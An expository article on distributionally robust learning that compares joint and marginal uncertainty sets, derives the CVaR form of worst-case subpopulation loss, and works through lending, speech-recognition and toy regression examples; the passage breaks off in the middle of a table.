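# Distributionally robust learning restricted to covariate shifts and hidden subpopulations

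## What is allowed to shift, and what stays fixed

Distributionally robust learning trains or tests a predictive model against the worst data distribution in a chosen collection, rather than the single distribution that produced the data. If the collection is very large, its worst distribution may resemble no real population, and a model that guards against it loses accuracy without any benefit. One way to limit the collection is to let only the distribution of inputs vary. The population may drift or shrink to an unrecorded subgroup, but the relation between an input and its label stays as it was in the original data.

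### Average loss and who is in the average

A predictor θ takes an input x, such as a sound recording, and returns a guess at a label y, such as the words spoken. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) scores the guess, with higher numbers for worse guesses. Ordinary training picks the θ with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The sample average estimates E[ℓ(θ; X, Y)], the expected loss under the distribution P that generated the examples.

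An average weights each group by its size, so a small group can fare badly without moving it much. This is well documented in speech recognition. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. On mainstream US English, the systems often had word error rates near zero. The gap between a standard accent and the worst-recognised one averaged 9 percentage points on the mildest dataset and 26 on the harshest, and it shrank reliably over time on only two of the eight. The developers' own tests would seldom have revealed this, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports gave any attention to accent diversity. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports mean error rates, over four commercial systems, of 15% for Caucasian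 American speakers and 23% for ChicanX speakers. In a test set with nine Caucasian American speakers for every ChicanX speaker, those rates would average 15.8%, only 0.8 points above the rate for Caucasian American speakers alone.

Training on the average loss can also produce a model that does poorly on a minority. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives a toy problem in which 85% of the population has inputs x between 0 and 1, with label x plus standard normal noise, and the other 15% has inputs between −1 and 0, with label exactly |x|. The model is a straight line through the origin, and the loss is the absolute error. A line of slope 1 has an expected loss of 0.80 on the majority, all of it due to noise, and 1 on the minority. A flat line halves the minority's loss to 0.5 but raises the majority's to 0.92. Slope 1 still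 has the lower overall average loss, at 0.83 compared with 0.86 for the flat line.

### Splitting the distribution in two

Any distribution over inputs and labels factors into two pieces:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) describes how likely each label is for a given input. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a bank trains a speech recogniser on calls from Ohio and then installs it in Glasgow. The callers' accents and background noise are different, but the correct transcript of a given recording is the same in both places. In contrast, a flat of the same size on the same street may sell for much more than it did five years ago. This is not covariate shift, because P(y | x) has changed.

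Covariate shift simplifies the accounting of loss. Define the conditional risk of a model at input x as its expected loss there, averaged over the labels that x can have:

μ(x) = E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | X = x]

For a given model, μ depends only on P(y | x), so a covariate shift does not change it. If the input distribution changes to Q, the model's expected loss becomes the average of the same μ over Q. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also uses this fact for an adversary who moves only the inputs.

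When the new input distribution is known, the standard remedy is to weight each training example by the density ratio and run ERM on the weighted losses. The density ratio is how much more probable the example's input is under the new distribution than under the old one. Often nobody knows the new distribution in advance. For this case, *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (2026) replaces the single list of weights with a set of plausible lists, which is already a form of distributionally robust learning.

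### A game with an adversary

In general form the problem is a game. The player picks a model, and an adversary, having seen it, picks the distribution on which it will do worst:

minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)]

Here 𝒰 is the uncertainty set, the collection of distributions the adversary can choose from. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call it the ambiguity set and trace the idea to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, who asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The adversary is a hypothetical device for stating a guarantee that the model's expected loss will not exceed the maximum under any distribution in 𝒰. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem". Auditing a finished model requires solving only this subproblem, while training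 also requires the outer minimisation. If 𝒰 contains only P, the problem is ordinary expected-loss minimisation.

For the sets relevant here, the adversary reweights P using nonnegative weights that average to one. The most important choice is what the weights may depend on.

| | Joint set | Marginal set |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | w(x, y), on input–label pairs | w(x), on inputs alone |
| P(x) | may change | may change |
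| P(y given x) | may change | stays fixed |
| Expected loss after reweighting | E[w(X, Y) · ℓ(θ; X, Y)] | E[w(X) · μ(X)] |

Duchi and colleagues call distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) over these two kinds of set joint DRO and marginal DRO. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, but one later defaults and the other repays. In joint DRO the adversary can put extra weight on the defaulter and drop the one who repaid, whereas in marginal DRO it must give both the same weight, because the weights can depend only on the files. Weights on inputs are a special case of weights on input-label pairs, so under the same cap on the weights, the joint worst-case loss is at least as high as the marginal one. The gap depends on how noisy the labels are.

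### Hidden subpopulations as reweightings

The weights still need a limit, but a cap of 3 or 20 means little by itself. Duchi and colleagues start instead from subpopulations whose membership the data do not record, sometimes because recording it is not allowed. Lenders in the United States, for example, may not ask applicants for racial information except to demonstrate compliance with anti-discrimination rules. The modeller cannot list such groups, but may be willing to state the minimum share α of the population that a group must make up to be protected.

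Suppose the input distribution P_X is a mixture

P_X = a·Q₀ + (1 − a)·Q₁

in which Q₀ is the input distribution of some subpopulation with share a, and Q₁ that of everybody else. The latent mixture set consists of every Q₀ for which such a decomposition exists with a at least α. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the same set, stated for whichever variables the modeller chooses to define groups by.

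This set contains exactly the reweightings of the inputs in which no input's density ratio exceeds 1/α. Duchi and colleagues give a short proof in an appendix.

If a subpopulation Q₀ makes up a share a ≥ α of the population, the mixture formula gives P_X(A) ≥ a·Q₀(A) for any set A of inputs, because the rest of the population cannot contribute a negative amount. Dividing by a gives Q₀(A) ≤ P_X(A)/a ≤ P_X(A)/α. Any region is therefore at most 1/α times as likely under Q₀ as under P_X, and a region with zero probability under P_X also has zero probability under Q₀, so the density ratio L(x) exists and lies between 0 and 1/α.

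Conversely, let L(x) be any function between 0 and 1/α whose average under P_X is one, and let Q₀ be P_X reweighted by L. We need a distribution Q₁ such that mixing Q₀ and Q₁ in proportions α and 1 − α gives P_X. For α below 1, we can take Q₁ to be P_X reweighted by (1 − αL(x))/(1 − α). This weight is never negative, because αL(x) is at most 1, and its average under P_X is (1 − α)/(1 − α) = 1, so Q₁ is a distribution. The mixture equals P_X because Q₀ contributes weight αL(x) and Q₁ contributes 1 − αL(x), which sum to 1 at every x.

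The second half always builds a group with a share of exactly α, so permitting larger groups adds nothing to the set. It also lets us interpret αL(x), which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that a person with input x belongs to the group. The group need not be a region of the input space. Of two people with the same x, one may belong and the other not, for unrecorded reasons, provided that those reasons carry no information about the label beyond what x provides.

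### The worst case as a tail average

The worst-case subpopulation loss is the highest average of μ that any group in the set can have. In terms of density ratios, it is the maximum of E[L(X)μ(X)] over functions L that lie between 0 and 1/α and average to one. This search over infinitely many functions reduces to a search over a single number.

Pick any number η. Because L averages to one,

E[Lμ] = η + E[L(μ − η)]

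Where μ(x) is above η, the term L(μ − η) is at most (μ − η)/α, by the cap on L. Where μ(x) is below η, the term is at most zero. Writing (t)₊ for t when t is positive and for zero otherwise,

E[Lμ] ≤ η + E[(μ(X) − η)₊]/α

This holds for every allowed L and every η, so the worst case is no higher than the smallest value that the right-hand side can take. The adversary can also reach that value. Let η be the (1 − α)-quantile of μ(X), a level that μ exceeds on at most a share α of the population and reaches or exceeds on at least a share α. Set L to 1/α above that level and to 0 below it, and give the inputs exactly at the level whatever weight makes the average come to one. Each inequality above is then an equality. Hence

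worst-case subpopulation loss = min over η of { E[(μ(X) − η)₊]/α + η }

The right-hand side is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, of μ(X), which is the average of its worst α fraction. The name comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) derived the minimisation formula for portfolio losses in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Their level β equals 1 − α, so a 95% CVaR in their notation has α = 0.05.

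Minimising over η yields the quantile. A small increase in η raises the second term at rate 1 and lowers the first at rate P(μ(X) > η)/α. These rates balance, and the expression reaches its minimum, when μ(X) exceeds η for exactly a share α of the population. The expression is convex in η, so a numerical search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Duchi and colleagues show that if the losses lie between 0 and M, the search can be restricted to that interval.

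Suppose, for illustration, that inputs take only five values and that α = 0.25. Then the density ratio can be at most 4.

| Input | Share of population | Conditional risk μ | Adversary's weight L | Share of worst subpopulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| x₄ | 0.12 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.48 |
| x₅ | 0.08 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.32 |

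The average risk over the whole population is 0.11. To build the worst quarter, the adversary takes all of x₅ and x₄, which together make up 20% of the population, and fills the remaining 5% with a third of x₃. The average risk in that group is 0.20 × 0.12 + 0.48 × 0.20 + 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.248, more than twice the population's.

The formula gives the same number without constructing the group. Set η to 0.12, the 75% quantile of μ. Only x₄ and x₅ have μ above η, so E[(μ − η)₊] = 0.12 × 0.08 + 0.08 × 0.28 = 0.032. Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.128, and adding η gives 0.248. Both η = 0.08 and η = 0.20 give a larger value, 0.264.

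Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that the loss distribution has no jumps, in which case CVaR is the average of the losses at or above the quantile. Applying this formula to the table would include all of x₃ instead of splitting it, and so average over 35% of the population. The result would be 0.211, which is too low. Li and colleagues state the result in a form that also covers jumps, as the average of the (1 − t)-quantiles of μ for t from 0 to α.

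At α = 1, the worst case is the plain average, 0.11. It rises as α falls until α reaches 0.08. At or below that value, the adversary can put all the weight on x₅, so the worst case stays at 0.40.

### Mixtures of inputs and mixtures of whole distributions

It is easy to write down a very similar mixture and get a different set. Suppose that the decomposition applies to the distribution of input–label pairs, P = a·Q₀ + (1 − a)·Q₁ with a at least α, and that nothing ties the labels in Q₀ to those in the population. The proof above goes through word for word with pairs in place of inputs, and the density ratio, still at most 1/α, may now depend on y. This is a joint set. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work it out and arrive at

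min over η of { E[(ℓ(θ; X, Y) − η)₊]/α + η }

which is the CVaR of the raw loss, where the marginal set gives the CVaR of the conditional risk. They describe their approach as more conservative than most methods for adapting a model to a new population, because it covers shifts in inputs and labels together instead of covariate shifts.

Both quantities are called "the loss of the worst subpopulation of size α". *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, a 2026 paper, calls the CVaR of the raw loss "marginal CVaR" because it pools the randomness of inputs and outcomes, but in Duchi and colleagues' terms that quantity belongs to joint DRO. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper averages the loss over labels before taking the worst fraction, or does not average over labels at all.

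The appropriate set depends on whether P(y | x) is the same in every group. If an unrecorded variable affects the label and its distribution differs between groups, then P(y | x) differs too, and the marginal set leaves out real subpopulations. If P(y | x) is the same in every group, the joint set protects "groups" defined partly by chance, such as the applicants who happened to default among many with the same file.

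The joint version is much easier to compute. Every example in a dataset has a loss, so one can sort the losses and average the largest α fraction. The marginal version requires estimating the conditional risk μ(x) first, because the data don't contain it. As Li and colleagues point out, μ(x) averages the loss over all the labels that could have occurred with an input, and most datasets hold only one label for each input.

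## How much pessimism the restriction removes

The marginal set averages the loss over each input's possible labels before taking the worst fraction, which cannot raise the result. The reduction is large when the loss varies a lot across an input's possible labels, and it can be zero when each input has only one.

### Why the joint worst case is never lower

Fix a cut-off η and an input x. The function (t − η)₊ is zero up to η and then rises at rate 1, so it is convex. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, and here it gives

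(μ(x) − η)₊ ≤ E[(ℓ(θ; X, Y) − η)₊ | X = x]

Suppose the loss at x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and η is 0.5. Then μ(x) is 0.5, so the left side is zero. The right side is 0.25, because a loss of 1 contributes 0.5 and a loss of 0 contributes zero rather than the −0.5 that would have offset it.

Now average both sides over the inputs, divide by α and add η. The left side becomes the expression whose minimum over η is the marginal worst case, and the right side becomes the corresponding expression for the joint one. Since the inequality holds at every η, it also holds between the two minima:

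marginal worst case ≤ joint worst case

There is also a limit to how far apart they can be. No weight exceeds 1/α, so for a nonnegative loss the joint worst case is at most 1/α times the average loss. The marginal worst case is at least the average loss. The joint value is therefore at most 1/α times the marginal one. A second bound involves the noise directly. Because (ℓ − η)₊ is at most (μ − η)₊ + (ℓ − μ)₊, and the positive part of ℓ − μ averages half of its absolute value,

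joint − marginal ≤ E|ℓ(θ; X, Y) − μ(X)| / (2α)

If the loss hardly depends on which label occurs, the restriction to covariate shifts changes little, unless α is very small.

The two values are equal exactly when the joint adversary has a best choice of weights that gives every label of an input the same weight. If it does, the marginal adversary can use those weights too and reach the same value. Conversely, if the values are equal, the marginal adversary's best weights are also best for the joint adversary. Duchi and colleagues mention the case in which Y is a deterministic function of X, so each input has only one label. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the labels are noisy, but losses range from 0.6 to 1 at some inputs and from 0 to 0.2 at all others. If the high-loss inputs make up exactly a share α of the population, both adversaries select exactly those inputs,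 and the values are equal.

### Two types of input

For example, a classifier might use borrowers' files, which come in only two types, to predict who will default. Type A makes up 80% of the population, and the classifier is wrong on 25% of it. Type B makes up the other 20%, and the classifier is wrong on 40% of it. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the conditional risk is 0.25 for type A and 0.40 for type B. The average error is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 40% = 28%.

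At α = 0.2, the marginal adversary chooses type B, which is exactly a fifth of the population, so the worst-case error rate is 40%. The joint adversary can also select borrowers by outcome. Because 28% of all predictions are wrong, it can choose a fifth of the population in which every prediction is wrong. This group could consist entirely of type A borrowers, on whom the classifier does better, because type A errors make up 0.8 × 25% = 20% of the population.

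At α = 0.5, the marginal adversary selects all of type B, which is 20% of the population, and another 30% of the population from type A. The error rate is (0.2 × 40% + 0.3 × 25%)/0.5 = 31%. The joint adversary selects all the errors, which are 28% of the population, and fills the rest of its half with correct predictions, so the error rate is 28%/0.5 = 56%.

| Minimum share α | Marginal worst case | Joint worst case |
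|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 28.75% | 35% |
| 1 | 28% | 28% |

The joint column follows a simple rule. Let e be the average error. Each wrong prediction can receive a weight of at most 1/α, so the errors can make up at most e/α of the reweighted population, and they can never make up more than all of it. The adversary can reach whichever limit is lower. Hence, for 0–1 loss,

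joint worst case = min(1, e/α)

The formula does not depend on the types. A classifier that is wrong on 56% of one half of the population and never wrong on the other half also has an average error of 28% and a joint worst case of 56% at α = 0.5. Its marginal worst case is 56% as well, compared with 31% for the original classifier. Of the two worst-case values, only the marginal one distinguishes a classifier whose errors are concentrated from one whose errors are spread out.

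Classifiers therefore rank the same by joint worst case as by average error, apart from ties at 100%. Suppose a lender could switch from the original classifier to one that is wrong on 28% of type A and 32% of type B. The average error would rise slightly, to 28.8%. At α = 0.5, the marginal worst case would fall from 31% to 29.6%, while the joint worst case would rise from 56% to 57.6%. A lender who used the joint figure out of concern for hidden subgroups would keep the original classifier, which is worse for type B.

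### The same result for other joint sets

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves the identity above for the worst α fraction of a dataset and concludes that, among deterministic classifiers, any that minimises the average error also minimises the joint worst case. An earlier theorem, in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018), covers a much wider family of joint sets, the f-divergence balls. An f-divergence measures how far a reweighted distribution is from the original by averaging f(w) over the population, where w is the weight on an input–label pair and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. A ball of radius δ contains every reweighting whose divergence is at most δ.

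Write R(θ) for a model's ordinary error rate and R_adv(θ) for its highest error rate over the ball. Theorem 1 of Hu and colleagues has two parts:

- If R_adv(θ₁) < 1, then R_adv(θ₁) < R_adv(θ₂) exactly when R(θ₁) < R(θ₂).
- If R_adv(θ₁) = 1, then every model with an error rate at least as high as that of θ₁ also has a worst-case error of 1.

This is because 0–1 loss takes only two values. Whatever weights the adversary chooses, averaging them separately over the wrong and the right predictions leaves the reweighted error rate unchanged and, because f is convex, does not increase the divergence. The adversary can therefore do just as well with two weights, r₁ for wrong predictions and r₀ for right ones. The constraints on these weights depend on the model only through its error rate p, and so does the resulting worst case, p·r₁. Hu and colleagues show that this worst case rises with p until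 it reaches 1.

Under the common divergence with f(t) = (t − 1)², a classifier with average error p has a worst-case error of p + √(δp(1 − p)), up to a maximum of 1. At δ = 0.5, the worst-case error is 60% for the lender's original classifier and 61% for the replacement, the same order as their average errors. Capping the weights at 1/α is a limiting case of the same family of divergences, which Duchi and Namkoong obtain by setting f to zero for weights up to 1/α and to infinity above that.

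A developer who chooses a setting, such as the strength of regularisation, by its worst-case error over the ball will therefore choose the one with the lowest ordinary error. Training against the ball can also raise ordinary error. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets against the worst case of a smooth stand-in for the error rate, and average test error was higher than with ERM on all eight, by between 0.1 and 5.6 percentage points. By Theorem 1, a classifier with higher ordinary error cannot have lower worst-case error over the ball, so these classifiers were no more robust in that sense than the ERM ones.

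Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the adversary weighting every input-label pair separately, and they propose letting it reweight only user-supplied groups. Restricting the adversary to covariate shifts also ties weights together, since all the labels of an input must share one weight. The conditional risk can then take any value between 0 and 1, so the argument that relies on the loss taking only two values no longer applies.

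However, the restriction reduces pessimism only if the labels are noisy. If each input has one correct label and the classifier is deterministic, μ(x) is either 0 or 1, so the marginal adversary can gather all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the marginal worst case is also min(1, e/α). Speech recognition is close to this case, because a clear recording has one correct transcript. For such tasks, the restriction removes almost no pessimism about the error rate unless the modeller also limits which input features the adversary may use.

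The identity need not hold for randomised classifiers, for a similar reason. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each with an error rate of 10%, at most one of which is wrong on any given example. Each has a joint worst case of 100% at α = 0.1. If one of the five is picked at random for each prediction, the expected loss on any example is at most 0.2, and the worst case falls to 20% with no change in average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher joint worst case than a deterministic one with the same average error.

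### Which points each adversary selects

In regression, the joint worst case is not a function of the average loss, so the difference between the sets appears in another way. Duchi and colleagues use a toy problem with a small noiseless group to the left of zero and a large noisy group to the right. They give the line of slope 1 as the ERM solution. Its error on the left is exactly 2|x|. On the right its error is only the noise, so the conditional risk is √(2/π), or about 0.80, at every input there.

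When α = 0.15, the true share of the left group, the marginal adversary selects the 15% of the population with the highest conditional risk. Every input on the right has a conditional risk of 0.80. Inputs to the left of about −0.4 have a higher risk, so the adversary takes all of them, which make up 9% of the population. It takes the remaining 6% from the right, because the left inputs nearer to zero have a lower conditional risk. The average loss of the selected 15% is 1.16, slightly above the left group's mean of 1.

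The joint adversary ranks individual points by observed loss and selects those above about 1.5. On the left, only points beyond −0.75 have losses that high, and they make up less than 4% of the population. On the right, about 13% of points have noise larger than 1.5 in magnitude. Because the right group is much bigger, these points make up three quarters of the selection. They are scattered across the interval from 0 to 1, among points with nearly identical inputs but small losses. The average loss of the selection is 1.89, nearly twice the left group's average loss.

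The two sets also disagree about which line is better:

| Line | Average loss | Marginal worst case | Joint worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 1.89 |
| Flat (slope 0) | 0.86 | 1.11 | 2.09 |

The flat line halves the left group's loss but lowers the marginal worst case only a little, because the marginal adversary switches to the far right, where the flat line now fits badly. The joint worst case rises because the joint adversary was already drawing mostly from the right, where the flat line's errors add to the noise.

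The example is less convincing as evidence that ERM neglects minorities. For the data as Duchi and colleagues define them, the slope with the lowest average loss is about 0.66, not 1. At that slope, the average loss is 0.83 for the left group and 0.81 for the right, so ERM does almost equally well on both groups.

### Groups made of unlucky labels

On the right of the toy problem, the joint adversary selects points that nothing distinguishes from their neighbours until the labels arrive. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) raise this problem for fairness guarantees in general. They want guarantees that cover very many subgroups, but they observe that nobody can insist on fairness to every subgroup, because any imperfect classifier could then be called unfair to the people it misclassified. They describe such a demand as "overfitting" a fairness constraint,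 and they limit their own guarantees to subgroups that reasonably simple rules can identify from recorded attributes.

Duchi and colleagues make the same criticism of joint sets. Random noise can give a model a high *observed* loss on some people even if its *expected* loss on people like them is low, and a joint set guards against the observed loss. They relate this to "gerrymandering", which is slightly confusing because Kearns and colleagues coined "fairness gerrymandering" for nearly the opposite problem. In the example Kearns and colleagues give, a classifier accepts all black men and white women and rejects everybody else. It treats the races equally and the sexes equally but rejects every black woman. The protected groups in that example are too coarse, whereas a joint set's groups are so fine that they can separate two people with the same recorded attributes by their later outcomes.

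A marginal set rules out that separation. It still permits groups with very irregular boundaries in input space, which the rules of Kearns and colleagues would exclude. Noise still matters, but only through its effect on the average loss at each input, μ(x). If borrowers with a certain file default unpredictably, μ(x) is high there and the marginal adversary may select all of them.

Wrong labels make the problem worse, because they tend to produce large losses when the model is right. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that joint DRO performed relatively poorly and trained very unstably on large real datasets, and identified sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause. *Contextures* (2025) describes a comparison in which label noise affected ERM only slightly but considerably worsened two joint methods, one based on CVaR, and made their training erratic.

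A common fix is to discard some of the data. In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), the optimisation removes the fraction ε of the probability mass with the highest losses, then takes the worst α fraction of the rest. This guards against gross errors, but selecting only by loss also discards members of a small group that the model serves badly. Averaging over labels avoids confusing the two, because one wrong label among many for similar inputs hardly changes μ(x), while consistently high losses keep it high.

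### When the joint set is the right one

All of this assumes that labels at a given input vary by chance. In the lender example, the variation could instead come from an unrecorded trait, such as an insecure job, that a quarter of the type A borrowers have. If the classifier is wrong about all of these borrowers and right about all the other type A borrowers, they form a real subpopulation with a share of 0.8 × 25% = 20% and an error rate of 100%. The joint worst case at α = 0.2 is then exactly right, and the marginal figure of 40% is far too optimistic. The files and outcomes would look the same whether the errors came from the trait or from chance, so the lender cannot use them to decide which figure to believe.

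Duchi and Namkoong give the general version of this argument. If an unrecorded variable U influences both inputs and labels, changing the distribution of U changes the distribution of input–label pairs. Joint sets can include such changes even if nobody has measured or named U. Duchi and colleagues favour the marginal set but accept that its assumption may be too optimistic. Their example is a model that predicts reoffending from the type of crime. If income and location affect reoffending, differ between racial groups and are missing from the data, the relation between crime type and reoffending is likely to differ between those groups.

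Changes in the distribution of labels given inputs seem to be common in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined transfers between places and times in five datasets drawn from US census and traffic records. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 transfers, and in 87% of these, changed labels given inputs accounted for more of the fall than changed inputs did. When they moved an income classifier from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, 89% of which came from changed labels given inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* reports the same tendency over 7,650 pairs of source and target populations, and contrasts it with image data, where changes in the inputs dominate. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to missing variables, because the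 pixels of an image usually contain most of what determines its label, while a row in a census table often does not.

This evidence counts against assuming that P(y | x) is fixed, but it does not show that an uncertainty set of a given size over joint distributions of x and y would cover the change. For example, Puerto Rico's population may not resemble any subpopulation that makes up a fifth of California's. A more realistic set also does not guarantee a better model. Liu and colleagues found that the DRO methods they tested were sensitive to their settings and varied considerably in performance.

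The joint set's other advantage is that it needs no estimate of the conditional risk μ(x). The marginal worst case does need one, because forbidding the joint adversary's weights to depend on the labels is not enough to produce it. If no input occurs twice in the data, any weights on the examples are also weights on the inputs, so the adversary can still select the largest losses. The two computed worst cases differ only once the analyst has pooled information across similar inputs to estimate μ(x). If that estimate is poor, the joint worst case is still an upper bound on the marginal one, apart from sampling error.

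## Choosing which variables may shift

Letting the adversary reweight only some of the recorded variables makes the conditional risk easier to estimate, because it is then conditioned on a few variables rather than the whole input. Modellers also often know which changes are likely, such as a new customer base or a new testing policy, and want the worst case over those changes alone.

### From one attribute to the whole record

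Li and colleagues call the variables that define the groups core attributes, written Z. The adversary's weights may depend on Z and nothing else, so the conditional risk becomes the average loss at each value of Z:

μ(z) = E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | Z = z]

The cap of 1/α and the CVaR formula stay the same. Li and colleagues treat Z as a design choice, which can range from a single variable to the input and label together.

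| What may shift | What it protects | What it leaves out | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute, such as country | Populations with a different mix of countries | Groups defined by combinations of attributes, and changes within a country | Simple to explain, and easy to estimate |
| Several core attributes Z | Any large enough group that differs in Z, including intersections such as older women on low incomes | Groups that differ from the population at the same value of Z | The modeller need not list the groups |
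| All inputs X | Any large enough group that differs in its inputs | Groups whose labels differ at the same input | The modeller need not choose attributes |
| Inputs and labels (X, Y) | Any large enough group, whatever sets it apart | Only groups with a share below α | Covers hidden confounders, and needs no estimate of μ |

Adding variables to Z never lowers the worst case. If Z′ contains all the variables in Z and some others, μ(z) is an average of μ(z′) over the added variables, and Jensen's inequality applies as it did when the added variable was the label.

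The increase can come entirely from a combination of attributes. Suppose that a loan classifier is wrong on 10% of younger borrowers in cities and older borrowers in rural areas, and on 30% of younger borrowers in rural areas and older borrowers in cities. Each of the four groups is a quarter of the population. The error rate is then 20% in both age groups, and also 20% in both cities and rural areas. At α = 0.25, the worst case is 20% if Z is age or place alone, 30% if Z is both, and 80% for the joint set.

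Li and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from genetic, demographic and clinical data. When they plotted the model's squared error by age and race together, rather than by each alone, its performance varied significantly across combinations of the two.

Letting all of X shift makes sense when nobody knows in advance which attributes matter. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* considers a developer who must choose a product's sensors before knowing the input distributions of its various users. The chosen sensors must remain sufficient across a range of those distributions.

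For images and clear speech recordings, however, letting all of X shift is usually too much, because each input has one correct label and the marginal worst-case error is therefore as high as the joint one. If Z is instead the country where somebody took the photograph, μ(z) is the error rate for that country, which is rarely 0 or 1. The adversary can then only give more weight to countries with high error rates, so the marginal worst-case error is lower than the joint one.

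Statisticians face the same choice when they ask whether a finding will hold elsewhere. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) notes that any finding breaks down under some change of distribution, so it is more useful to know which changes break it. A correlation might barely vary with socioeconomic status but vary a lot with age. *The s-value* (2021) proposes a score between 0 and 1 for how sensitive an estimate is to a shift in one chosen variable, with the distribution of everything else given that variable held fixed. A modeller could screen candidate attributes similarly by computing the worst-case loss for each at the same α. But screening them one at a time would miss the problem in the loan example, where neither age nor place alone shows a difference.

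### The rest of the input is treated like the label

Suppose that X consists of two parts, X₁ and X₂, and only the distribution of X₁ may change. Duchi and colleagues point out that this needs no new theory, because one can treat X₁ as the input and the pair (X₂, Y) as the label, and apply the marginal set as before. In their example, popular image datasets come mostly from western Europe and the United States, and a developer may want a model that works equally well in other places. Here X₁ is the location, X₂ is the image and Y is what the image shows.

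The predictor can still use the whole input. Only the adversary's view of it changes, because

E[w(X₁) · ℓ(θ; X, Y)] = E[w(X₁) · μ(X₁)], where μ(x₁) = E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | X₁ = x₁]

The conditional risk now averages over all the images from a location as well as their labels. High loss on an image for reasons unrelated to location therefore counts as random variation, as high loss from an unusual label did before.

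This smaller set rests on a stronger assumption. The quantity that has to stay fixed is now

P(x₂, y | x₁) = P(x₂ | x₁) · P(y | x₁, x₂)

Covariate shift in all of X requires only the distribution of labels given X to stay fixed. Here the distribution of images within each location must also stay fixed. If a dataset's Kenyan photographs are mostly tourists' pictures of wildlife, giving them more weight protects a population with more of those pictures but does little for people who photograph their kitchens in Nairobi.

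Core attributes need not be inputs to the model at all. Li and colleagues define Z separately from X, and it may hold demographic variables or metadata that the predictor never receives. In that case, reweighting Z can change the distribution of labels given inputs:

Q(y | x) = Σ_z Q(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

If half the borrowers with identical files have insecure jobs, and 50% of those borrowers default compared with 10% of the others, the default rate for that file is 30%. In a group where 80% have insecure jobs, it is 42%. A lender who records job security in Z for an audit, without giving it to the model, can therefore account for this change, even though a set that only allows the marginal distribution of X to shift would exclude it. The lender then assumes that the distribution of labels given X and Z stays fixed, which is more plausible if Z contains the variable that would otherwise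 be a hidden confounder.

### Shifting one conditional distribution

Some foreseeable changes don't change the population. For example, a hospital may start to order more blood tests for the same kinds of patients, and a diagnostic model that relies on test orders may then get worse. An adversary that reweights all the inputs is a poor guide to this risk, because the easiest way to raise the loss may be to put more weight on older patients.

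Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, therefore sort the recorded variables into three groups. Immutable variables S keep their distribution. Mutable variables W may change their distribution given S. The remaining variables V follow from the other two as they did before:

P(s, w, v) = P(s) · P(w | s) · P(v | s, w)

The adversary may replace only the middle factor. The label can belong to any of the three groups. (In the original notation, the immutable variables are Z and the minimum share is 1 − α.)

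Let μ(w, s) be the expected loss given W and S, and let h(w, s), between 0 and 1, be the probability that the adversary selects a record with those values. The worst-case loss is

maximum over h of E[h(W, S) · μ(W, S)] / α, subject to E[h(W, S) | S = s] = α for every s

The constraint forces the adversary to take the same fraction α of the records at each value of S, so the selected group has the same distribution of S as the population. This means the density ratio h/α must average to one at every s, rather than only overall as in the marginal set.

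The argument that led to the CVaR formula now applies at each s separately. Each value of S needs its own cut-off, so the single number η becomes a function:

worst-case loss = min over functions η of E[ (μ(W, S) − η(S))₊ / α + η(S) ]

The best η(s) is the (1 − α)-quantile of μ(W, S) among records with S = s, so the worst case is an average of CVaRs, one for each value of S. It cannot exceed the worst case for unrestricted reweighting of S and W, because a constant η is allowed in the minimisation. Estimation is harder, however, because the analyst has to fit a quantile function instead of a single number.

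For example, let S be age and W be whether a doctor ordered a test, with half of the patients old and half young.

| Patients | Share of age group | Error rate μ | Share of age group in worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, tested | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
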